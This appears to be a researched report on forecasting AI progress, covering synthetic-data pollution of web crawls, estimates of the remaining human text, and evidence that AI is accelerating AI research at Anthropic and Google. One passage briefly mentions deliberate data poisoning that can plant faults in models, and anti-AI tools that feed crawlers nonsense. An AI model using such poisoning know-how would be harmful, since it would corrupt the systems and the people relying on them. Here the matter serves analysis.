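The alarming and reassuring results are mostly compatible. Shumailov and colleagues saw only a minor decline when they kept 10% of the original data, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw collapse when they kept none. Their conclusions differ mainly because they made different assumptions about how developers will train future models.

| Assumption | More alarming | More reassuring |
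|---|---|---|
| Old data | Developers discard it | Developers keep it |
| New real data | None, or a rapidly shrinking share | A large, steady share |
| Choice of outputs | Favors typical or familiar ones | Neutral, or based on accurate checks |
| Standard for success | Error keeps falling | Error stays within a limit |

The first assumption is probably the easiest to judge. Developers have little reason to delete a good collection of older text, so experiments that replace all the data are a poor guide to what will happen by default, though they are still useful for studying how errors spread. Whether the second and third assumptions hold depends on how much of the web is machine-written and how well developers filter it.

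The last assumption matters most for forecasts of pace. With enough old data, a catastrophic collapse is unlikely, but a model could avoid collapse and still improve very slowly, as in Turgeman and Tirer's example with 1% real data. None of these experiments comes close to the scale of today's leading models, and most include nothing like software that checks answers. They give good reasons to watch for slower gains from pretraining, but they can't be used to predict when the slowdown would come or how large it would be.

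## Judging whether scarce or polluted data will slow AI

Researchers have estimated how much good text developers still have and how much machine-written text gets into real training runs, two questions that the experiments on model collapse leave open. They have also trained models on older and newer text, and on deliberate mixtures of human and machine writing, to see how much the source matters.

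### How much human text exists

The best-known estimate of the supply is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which the researchers later updated with figures for 2024. They estimated that Google's index held about 250 billion pages. Samples from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web, suggested that an average page had about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At about four bytes per token, that gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, the researchers arrived at a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

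Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that developers could keep only 10% to 40% of it and lose little performance. But a model can learn from the same text several times, which they thought could increase the effective supply by a factor of three to five. The two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

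The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion in 4.2 years. The full forecasting model, which also allowed for slower growth in computing power, gave a median date of 2028 and a range of 2026 to 2032. Developers often train small models on extra text because small models are cheaper to run. If they did this with their largest models too, the date would be about a year earlier.

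The date when training text runs out depends more on how fast training sets grow than on how much text exists. At 2.4-fold annual growth, four times as much text would last only 19 months longer. If training sets grew 1.5-fold a year instead, they would take nine years to reach 400 trillion tokens.

### How the forecast has held up

The figures developers have published so far fit the assumed growth in demand. Alibaba's Qwen3, from April 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times as many as Meta's Llama 3 a year earlier. But Qwen3's total includes some machine-written text, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish comparable figures for their leading models.

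OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes Elon Musk's claim that AI developers have exhausted all human data, and a similar remark about "peak data" by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. It points out that almost all the large models relied heavily on the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion more tokens. But using all of it would delay the shortage by only a year and a half and would gravely violate users' privacy.

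Whether text has run out also depends on the quality required. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the supply of high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens and says training sets are already close to that limit. Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 400 trillion is 40 times as large, mostly because they counted more ordinary web pages and allowed for repetition. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of 15 trillion tokens taken from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. When the team kept only pages that a classifier rated as educational, 1.3 trillion tokens were left.

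Website owners are also closing off some training data. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) notes that the New York Times now blocks both OpenAI's crawler and Common Crawl. More than 80% of GPT-3's training tokens came from Common Crawl, so such blocks could matter a good deal. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) points out that no filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

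Developers have bought some replacement text. OpenAI has licensed articles from publishers such as News Corp, and Anthropic bought millions of printed books and scanned them. A million books of 80,000 words each contain only about 0.1 trillion tokens, less than 1% of FineWeb, so their main value is probably their quality. Paying people to write new text would cost far more. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

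Data other than text might help. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that video holds the equivalent of one to ten quadrillion tokens, but warns that a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated 1.35 quadrillion tokens for video and thought images and video together would not be enough to prevent a shortage.

Reinforcement learning, which needs little new human text, has probably done more than any of these to make the forecast less alarming. Villalobos and colleagues estimated when text would run out if training sets kept growing as before. They did not predict that AI would stall in 2028, and expected that developers would probably find ways around the shortage. They cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave a 10% chance that a lack of data would stop AI from scaling. The date is still untested, since the forecast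 range has only just begun and nobody outside the leading labs knows how much text those labs use.

### How much of the web is machine-written

The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, August 2026) tested 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots using Open Pangram, a program that looks for patterns typical of AI writing. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of all pages and 35% of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed significant signs of AI authorship.

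The 35% figure is less certain. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to Pew Research Center's methodology for the study, and these pages may not be typical. Open Pangram also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and most of those flags were probably false alarms.

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* counts only new English-language articles. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran three detectors on 55,400 articles and averaged the results. The share that was mainly AI-written reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Each detector wrongly flagged less than 2% of older articles. The detectors also missed less than 2% of the test articles that Graphite generated with three recent models, but Graphite did not test AI-generated articles that a person had edited. Its earlier study used one detector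 with a false-alarm rate of 4.2%, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), and gave estimates about three percentage points higher.

Detector errors can distort such counts in either direction. If a detector flags a share q of pages, catches a share s of machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, then

true share = (q − f) / (s − f)

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages in all languages. They estimated f from pages archived before 2022, when almost nothing on the web was machine-written, and s from texts of known origin. They found AI-generated or AI-edited text on 24% of pages in August 2026. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

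For English pages alone, Visokay and colleagues estimated 33%, more than three times Pew's 10%. They criticize Pew for not correcting its count, but the correction alone can't explain the gap. They found that Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text. With that figure and Pew's false-alarm rate of 1%, the formula raises Pew's estimate only to about 13%. The rest of the gap probably comes from other choices, such as how strict to make the detector and which parts of a page to test. Visokay and colleagues also counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. The current share is therefore quite uncertain, though both studies show it rising.

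Graphite's plateau is compatible with this continued rise because Graphite measured new articles, while Visokay and colleagues measured everything on the web at a given time, including shop pages and company sites. If the machine-written share of new pages stayed at half, the share across the whole web would still rise towards half as new pages replaced old ones.

AI-written text is most common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many important sites linked to them, and found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the lowest group and 11.6% in the highest. The rate was about 6% on .edu and .gov sites, compared with nearly 30% on .com sites. A developer who favors well-linked and institutional sites will therefore collect less AI text, even without using a detector.

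### Whether newer text trains worse models

The most direct test is to train the same model on text from different years. In the technical report *FineWeb*, Hugging Face describes training two 1.8-billion-parameter models on each of the dataset's 96 web crawls, using 27 billion tokens per model. Some crawls produced much worse models than others, for reasons the team could not identify. The latest crawls produced models that did well, even though phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", had become much more frequent in them. The team concluded that machine-written text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even help, but warned that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

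That evidence is reassuring, but the newest crawls in the test dated from the first half of 2024, when the web was much cleaner. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 7% of .com pages contained AI text in February and March of that year, less than a quarter of the present share. Newer crawls can also contain more leaked test questions, which would make the models trained on them look better. Hugging Face looked for leaks but found no clear explanation. *Gaperon* (2025), a study of French and English models, found that some quality filters increase the share of leaked questions, so careful cleaning doesn't remove this problem.

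Other researchers have made machine-written text on purpose and varied how much of it they used. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to three billion parameters. They compared unfiltered web pages with web pages that a model had rephrased and with textbook-style chapters that a model had written from keywords or outlines.

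With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same error five to ten times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text alone. The textbook-style text did notably worse by itself. Mixed in at one-third, it beat plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but at two-thirds it did worse than plain web text. Kang and colleagues fitted scaling laws to these results and projected that every mixture would eventually reach a lower error than unfiltered web text, which contradicts the idea that any synthetic text must reduce the best performance a model can reach.

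Part of the benefit may have come from cleaning up messy pages, since the comparison text was unfiltered. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used a harder comparison, a carefully filtered web collection. Models trained on that collection scored 13.8 on a combined set of tests. Small models then rewrote web pages as tables, tutorials, math problems or lists of questions and answers. Mixing these rewrites with ordinary web text improved the score at every synthetic share from 10% to 90%, with a peak of 16.8 when 60% to 80% of the text was synthetic.

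Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rephrased text was around 30%. Much of their disagreement with Niklaus and colleagues may be due to how each team measured success. Kang's team measured error in predicting mostly human-written text, while Niklaus's team used test questions, which resemble some of the rewritten text. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that matching a test's format well is different from having better data in general. Their models also did worse on two tests of everyday common sense, and they found that rewriting could not replace the variety of ordinary web text.

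In the experiments, variety in the generated text mattered more than how well it followed instructions. Qwen 3 followed the instructions for writing math problems in all 1,000 outputs checked, but 115 of them began with identical text. SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time, but its text varied more, and models trained on it performed better.

These studies are good evidence that machine authorship is not harmful in itself, but weaker evidence about pollution, because the researchers chose the source pages, knew which text was synthetic and mostly kept the content of human writing. A website that publishes thousands of AI articles to attract search traffic may generate them from only a list of keywords, which would make them more like the textbook-style text that did badly in large amounts. Both teams also tested only one round of training on synthetic text, so they could not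 see whether errors build up from one generation of models to the next.

### What developers can do

Developers can use detectors to filter out machine-written text, but detectors also discard some human writing, and they make more mistakes on real web pages than on tests. Visokay and colleagues set one detector, Open Pangram, to wrongly flag 1% of human text in a test collection. On old web pages, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of pages in English and 28.5% of pages in English and another language.

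Quality filters select pages by how useful they seem, regardless of who wrote them. They will keep a good machine-written explanation and drop a bad human one, which may be what a developer wants. But they can fail to remove text that looks normal but has no useful content. Deliberate poisoning is a separate danger because it can plant particular faults in a model without slowing general progress. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that FineWeb's filters keep about 3% of the archived pages from one tool that feeds nonsense to AI crawlers.

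Developers can also generate mathematics and code and keep only what passes a software check. Ordinary prose is harder to verify, but a rewritten page can at least be checked against the human original. *RePro* (2025) trains a model to rewrite web pages and rewards it for both quality and faithfulness to the original. Rewriting could also extend the supply of data, since developers normally discard most of what they collect. In one of Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, replacing half of a high-quality training set with rewritten low-quality pages raised the score from 11.8 to 13.0.

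Records of where text came from would make filtering easier. Some researchers have proposed watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that a model leaves in its output, but few developers use them. Dated archives are more useful for now. Any page that Common Crawl captured before ChatGPT's release is almost certainly human-written, even if the site has since changed hands. But these older captures contain nothing about later events, so a model still has to learn recent facts from the polluted part of the web.

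Developers can also change how a model learns. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, noticed that a model assigns higher probabilities to text it wrote itself than to unfamiliar text. They therefore skip any token that the model already predicts with high confidence. If p is the probability of the correct token and γ is the cutoff, typically 0.9, then

loss = −log p if p ≤ γ, and 0 if p > γ

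The skipped tokens have no effect on training, so the model learns more from rarer words. The researchers trained small language models in six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote the existing data and the researchers added some new human text, until only about 15% of the total was human. With the altered loss, models could train on 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance fell below a set level.

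The method may work less well on the open web. It relies on a model recognizing its own style, but web pages come from many models, and people write plenty of predictable words too. The method is also sensitive to the cutoff. In a simulation with a bell curve, a cutoff of 0.85 greatly delayed the loss of variety, while 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit.

Developers can also get more from the same text. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year, partly by using data more efficiently. But repeating the same text eventually stops working. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, and that models trained too many times on the same text begin to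 overfit.

### A polluted crawl in numbers

Suppose a developer collects 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb, and 35% of them are machine-written. That is 5.25 trillion machine-written tokens and 9.75 trillion human ones. A filter then removes 80% of the machine-written text and, by mistake, 5% of the human text. That leaves about 9.3 trillion human tokens and 1.05 trillion machine-written ones, so about 10% of the remaining text is machine-written.

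In the scaling law, the part of the error that depends on data is B/Dᵝ. A widely used fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, from 2022, has an exponent β of 0.28. If the remaining machine text teaches the model nothing but does no harm, this part of the error rises, compared with 15 trillion human tokens, by a factor of

(15/9.26)^0.28 = 1.14

or about 14%. Wrongly discarded human text accounts for only about 1.5 percentage points of the increase. Most of it comes from having fewer human pages in the first place.

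The table repeats the calculation for other levels of pollution. The last column shows how long training sets would take to make up the loss if they grew 2.4-fold a year, as in the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues.

| Machine-written share of the crawl | Human tokens left | Machine share after filtering | Rise in data-limited error | Data growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.4 trillion | 5% | 8% | 4 months |
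| 35% | 9.3 trillion | 10% | 14% | 7 months |
| 50% | 7.1 trillion | 17% | 23% | 10 months |
| 70% | 4.3 trillion | 33% | 42% | 17 months |
| 90% | 1.4 trillion | 65% | 93% | 32 months |

The effect on total error is much smaller. In the same 2022 fit, limited data accounts for only about 0.08 of the total error of 1.8 for a model with 400 billion parameters. Raising that part by 14% adds less than 1% to the total. This could still matter, since some skills appear only once the total error is low enough.

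A constant level of pollution sets a developer back once, after which the error falls at the same percentage rate as before. Pollution keeps slowing progress only if the machine-written share keeps rising. If that share rose from 35% to 43% in a year, roughly the current rate of increase on the web, the human text in each crawl would grow 2.1-fold instead of 2.4-fold, and the developer would lose just under two months of data growth that year. Progress would slow but not stop, and a developer who kept older text would do better.

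The calculation is too optimistic if the remaining machine text consistently leaves out rare words and facts, because the error would eventually stop falling. It is also too optimistic if crawls stop growing, because growth would no longer make up for the loss. It is too pessimistic if the machine text is useful, as it was in the experiments with rephrased pages.

### What the recent speed-up can and can't tell us

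Visokay and colleagues estimate that the machine-written share of the web rose from about 2% in February 2023 to 24% in August 2026. AI progress sped up over much of the same period. If pollution were enough to stall AI in general, some sign of it should probably have appeared by now, so the claim that pollution has already stalled AI is hard to defend.

The speed-up does not show that pollution is harmless. Reinforcement learning supplied much of the recent progress and could have hidden weaker gains from pretraining. Developers also filter their data and keep old text, so their models may have been trained on much less machine-written text than a random sample of the web contains. Nobody knows how fast AI would have improved with a cleaner web. Over the next year or two, data problems will probably reduce the gains from pretraining somewhat, but there is little reason to expect a general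 stall because of them.

Harm is more likely to affect what models know about rare facts and recent events. Models tend to leave rare facts out when they write, and a small gap in a model's knowledge is easy to miss because it hardly changes the average score. Recent events are at risk because the clean archives don't cover them.

Smaller languages have less text to begin with, and filters work less well on them. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 17% of pages with no English contained AI text, about half the share for English. But the detector Open Pangram caught only 36% of the machine-written text in their multilingual test, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages they hadn't tested. If the filter in the example caught only 36% of machine-written text, the machine-written share after filtering would be 27% instead of 10%.

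Several kinds of evidence would reveal harm before it showed up in overall scores:

- Someone repeats the FineWeb test on crawls from 2025 and 2026 and the newer text trains worse models, even with the same filters and private test questions.
- Models trained on text from after 2022 improve more slowly as the amount of data grows than models trained on the same amounts of older text. This would be the most worrying result for a forecast of pace.
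- New models keep improving on common knowledge but get worse on rare facts or in smaller languages. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues built a suitable test, which checks whether a model finds a true statement from its training text more probable than a false one.
- Removing machine-written pages from a training set improves a model more than removing the same number of human pages of similar quality. If it makes no difference, the problem is bad writing in general, and an ordinary quality filter should be enough.

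## Allowing for feedback, including AI that speeds up AI research

The forecasts so far have treated the pace of AI progress as independent of AI itself. But AI now does some of the work of improving AI, so the pace may depend on how good AI has become.

### When the output changes the rate

A growth process is nonlinear in the strict sense when its percentage growth rate depends on the level it has reached, though people often call progress "nonlinear" when they only mean that it is uneven. Savings at a fixed interest rate grow by the same percentage whatever the balance, so they aren't nonlinear in the strict sense, and two accounts that start 1% apart stay 1% apart. When the growth rate does depend on the level, a small initial difference can become a large one.

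The best-known example is the logistic map, a version of the S-curve that moves in steps:

xₙ₊₁ = a xₙ (1 − xₙ)

Here x is the level as a share of the maximum, 1 − x is the room left, and a is the growth factor when the level is low. If a is 2, a process that starts at 30% and one that starts at 30.1% both settle at 50% within a few steps. If a is 3.2, the level ends up alternating between about 51% and 80%. If a is 4, the level never settles, and after ten steps the first process is at 4% and the second at 62%. Mathematicians call this chaos, meaning that a tiny error in the starting level ruins the forecast even though nothing in the formula is random.

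There is little evidence that technologies behave this way. In *Chaoslike states can be expected before and after logistic growth*, Modis and Debecker (1992) used a related formula to argue that growth turns erratic before and after an S-curve. Phillips, Hwang and Limprayoon (2016), in *Inflection points and industry change*, reproduce two of their examples, American coal production and world energy use per person. Both measure production or consumption, not technical performance. Modis and Debecker admitted that the swings in their formula die out, so it does not produce true chaos. They also wrote that whether a peak belongs to the old curve or the next one is sometimes "a simple question of taste", which makes their claim hard to test. Phillips and colleagues cite other researchers who think uncertainty is greatest in the middle of the curve, or that it lasts throughout.

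Records of AI progress couldn't show whether it is chaotic. METR's confidence interval for a single model's time horizon often spans a factor of two in each direction, and measurement error that large would look much like chaos.

### Ten doublings at three ratios

Feedback can ruin a forecast without any chaos. Suppose a measure takes five months to double for the first time, and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

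5 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months

or simply 5n months if r is 1.

| r | 3 doublings | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14 months | 20 months | 33 months | 44 months |
| 1 | 15 months | 25 months | 50 months | 100 months |
| 1.1 | 17 months | 31 months | 80 months | 286 months |

The fastest and slowest cases are three months apart after three doublings, a difference that measurement error could easily hide, but almost four years apart after ten.

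At r = 0.9, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 50 months. No real technology could do that, so r must eventually rise back to 1 or above. A forecaster who uses an r below 1 should therefore say how many doublings they expect it to last.

### What raises and lowers the ratio

Two opposed forces determine r. Better AI speeds up research, but each further improvement also tends to take more research, because people find the easy ones first. If a doubling takes h times as much research as the one before, and researchers get through it u times as fast, then

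r = h / u

Suppose each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, while the better AI it produces makes research 30% faster. Each doubling would then take 2/1.3, or about 1.54, times as long as the one before. To keep the pace constant, developers would have to add enough staff and computing power to speed up research by a further 54% with each doubling. Developers have been adding both for years, so a steady trend does not show that improvements have stayed equally easy to find.

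Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI would have to help researchers in order to double the overall pace. The calculation has three steps:

1. Models improve because developers use more computing power to train them and because they find better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve by more than twice as much. For example, if methods used to supply half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three times.
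2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of labor times computing power. With no extra computing power, labor must become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is a tenfold gain.

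Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra found surprisingly close. Self-reports elsewhere are much lower. Participants in a May 2026 survey thought AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and their speed by 3 times (METR, 2026). METR expects speed gains to overstate value gains, and saw reasons to doubt even the lower figures for value. Participants put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

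Under Cotra's assumptions, doubling labor would make methods improve about 1.4 times as fast and raise the overall pace by only about 20%. Either Anthropic's researchers get far more out of AI than the people METR surveyed, perhaps because they have better models, or AI accounts for less of the company's speed-up than Cotra thinks.

The square-root rule may also be too generous, since it allows any amount of extra labor to make up for a lack of experiments. A commenter on a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, considered the opposite extreme, in which coding and other work can't replace each other at all. If the other work originally took half of researchers' time, even instant coding could at most double their output.

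### Inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about feedback is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two or three people at the company for 11 weeks, ending in late October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or three times.

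The published evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

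METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

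Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This included estimates of progress in methods and details of bottlenecks. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The result deserves weight because METR had unusual access and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, but it is closer to an informed expert judgment than to a repeatable measurement.

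Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated, which the company meets if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed their early warning threshold by mid-July. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

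Even a confirmed doubling of the pace would not reveal r, because it compares two averages. At least three histories could produce it:

- The models made one jump and then continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's public models alone could support this reading, with the jump at Claude Mythos, but that the scores of its unreleased models contradict it.
- The pace rose once and then stayed at its new level, so r is 1 again. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that seems to have begun with the first reasoning models in 2024. A new training method could cause such a change without any feedback.
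- The pace is still rising. If it doubled gradually over five doublings of ability, r was 2^(−1/5), or 0.87.

### Who paid for the experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has good reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

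progress in methods ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Progress rises fourfold if labor and experiment compute both rise fourfold, but only 2.1-fold if labor alone does. Splitting METR's 80% in proportion to the exponents attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experiment compute.

The split assumes that each extra unit of computing power costs the same. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, AI would account for the full 80% only if the unit cost rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of the amount used.

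Dividing the credit between AI and the extra chips is partly arbitrary, because Anthropic might not have wanted the extra experiments without AI to help run them. But forecasters need to know whether both inputs can keep growing. If much of the speed-up depended on moving chips from other uses into research, it will weaken when few are left to move, even if AI keeps getting better at research.

### Dates that moved to 2027

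The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, revised its forecasts five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. By that estimate, the actual speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months before the update, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

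The group mainly forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had previously given a 50% chance of this before 2029. Everyone in the group now thinks it will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

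| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
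| Extending self-reported gains in labor | Mid-2028 |

The dates are less independent than they look. Several rely on Anthropic's data or its staff's impressions, and the group says METR's report influenced it more than anything else. The first date became later when the group assumed a speed-up from AI of only 1.2 times in May, because this implied that the speed-up was growing more slowly than in most of the model's runs.

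The same two figures give a rough value for r. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, while time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, implies an r of about 0.8. If Anthropic's overall pace had instead risen only 1.3-fold, the lower figure that METR said would not surprise it, and AI caused 80% of that increase, then AI's contribution in November was a factor of about 1.24 and r would be 0.98. Both values of r are compatible with METR's range, but 0.8 implies an explosion within a couple of years, while 0.98 implies almost ordinary exponential growth.

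The lower figure would also fit Greenblatt's earlier expectation, reported by Mowshowitz, of a speed-up between 1.15 and 1.3 times this year. When an uncertain estimate contradicts a forecasting model this strongly, either could be wrong. Lifland and colleagues have good reason to make their dates earlier, but a forecaster who gave proper weight to the lower part of the estimate's range would move them less.

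### Two accounts from Google

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. AI was automating some components of the research, but humans remained involved. Decrypt reported that Google's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

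A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

Both accounts could be true. If each improvement takes more research than the last, AI could do a large share of the work and still only keep the pace steady, with r close to 1. More frequent releases don't prove that progress is faster either, since each release might be a smaller step. The October report is better evidence about pace because it addressed that question directly, whereas an executive could use "a major factor" to describe almost any useful contribution. But the report covers only the period before October, and feedback could have grown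 since then.

### Could the loop sustain itself?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argued in September that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress very fast by the standards of other technologies, but thinks that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and that better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down.

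Suppose each unit of progress leads to g further units, which lead to g² more, and so on. If g is less than 1, the total is 1/(1 − g). A loop that is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself has a g of 0.1 to 0.2, so feedback would raise the pace by 11% to 25%. While the pace was rising, r would be below 1. It would then return to 1 for as long as staff and computing power kept growing as before. If g is more than 1, the total has no limit, and progress could keep accelerating without more staff or computing power.

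METR's estimate, which came out after Naam's article, implies a stronger loop. A 1.7-fold increase in pace requires g to be about 0.4, or higher if the pace is still rising. This contradicts Naam's figure for the strength of the loop more than his conclusion, because 0.4 is still well below 1. A company could double its pace and still be far from an intelligence explosion. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

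Ege Erdil, another sceptic, kept to a long timeline after METR's report. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

### Observations that would pin r down

The most direct method is to time successive doublings on an unchanged test. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months, five doublings will take about 15 months at r = 0.9, 18 at r = 1 and 22 at r = 1.1. An error of one doubling in the final score would shift the measured time by about as much as the gaps between these figures, so a clear answer might not come until 2028. The test would also need tasks of well over 1,000 hours, since five doublings from 40 hours is 1,280.

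Measuring the two forces separately could be quicker. A company could estimate u by giving similar research teams different generations of models and comparing how much each achieved. Comparing teams with and without AI would be simpler, but METR (2026) has been looking for better methods because such trials have become unreliable. People who depend on AI may refuse to take part, or hold back the tasks they most want its help with.

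To estimate h, a company could record how much labor and experiment compute it used for each successive improvement of the same size, such as halving the computing power needed to reach a given score. If each improvement takes twice the effort of the last, AI help must also double the speed of research each time to keep r at 1 without more staff or chips. Anthropic probably has much of this information already, since METR lists estimates of progress in methods among the redacted evidence.

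If the growth of one company's experiment compute slowed but its models kept improving at the same pace, AI help would probably be making up the difference, and Tadepalli's explanation would look weaker. It would also look weaker if progress accelerated similarly at several companies with equally good models but different amounts of computing power.

Until someone publishes such data, r will remain uncertain, and that uncertainty affects long forecasts far more than short ones. A measure that initially doubles in 3.6 months would grow 14-fold in a year at r = 0.9, tenfold at r = 1 and eightfold at r = 1.1. Over two years, it would grow about 1,400-fold, 100-fold and 40-fold respectively.

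## Judging forecasters and writing a forecast that can be scored

The pace of AI progress depends partly on discoveries that nobody has made yet. Forecasters can't list these in advance, so it may not be possible to forecast the pace at all.

### What Popper's argument rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that history as a whole was unpredictable for this reason. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the idea that history follows laws that let people predict it. *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review by Herbert Marcuse, sums up his main argument: the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and no rational or scientific method can predict that growth, so none can predict the course of history.

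Popper's reason for the second premise was that anyone who knew today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. This argument is convincing when applied to the content of discoveries. Nobody in 2025 could have described a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without having one. But someone could have given AI a 5% chance of finding a proof within a year without knowing what it would contain. Similarly, an insurer knows roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

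Forecasters can therefore still predict rates and ranges, but Popper warned that trends, unlike laws, last only as long as the conditions behind them. A new training method can change those conditions, and a forecaster who can't foresee the method can't predict when the change will come.

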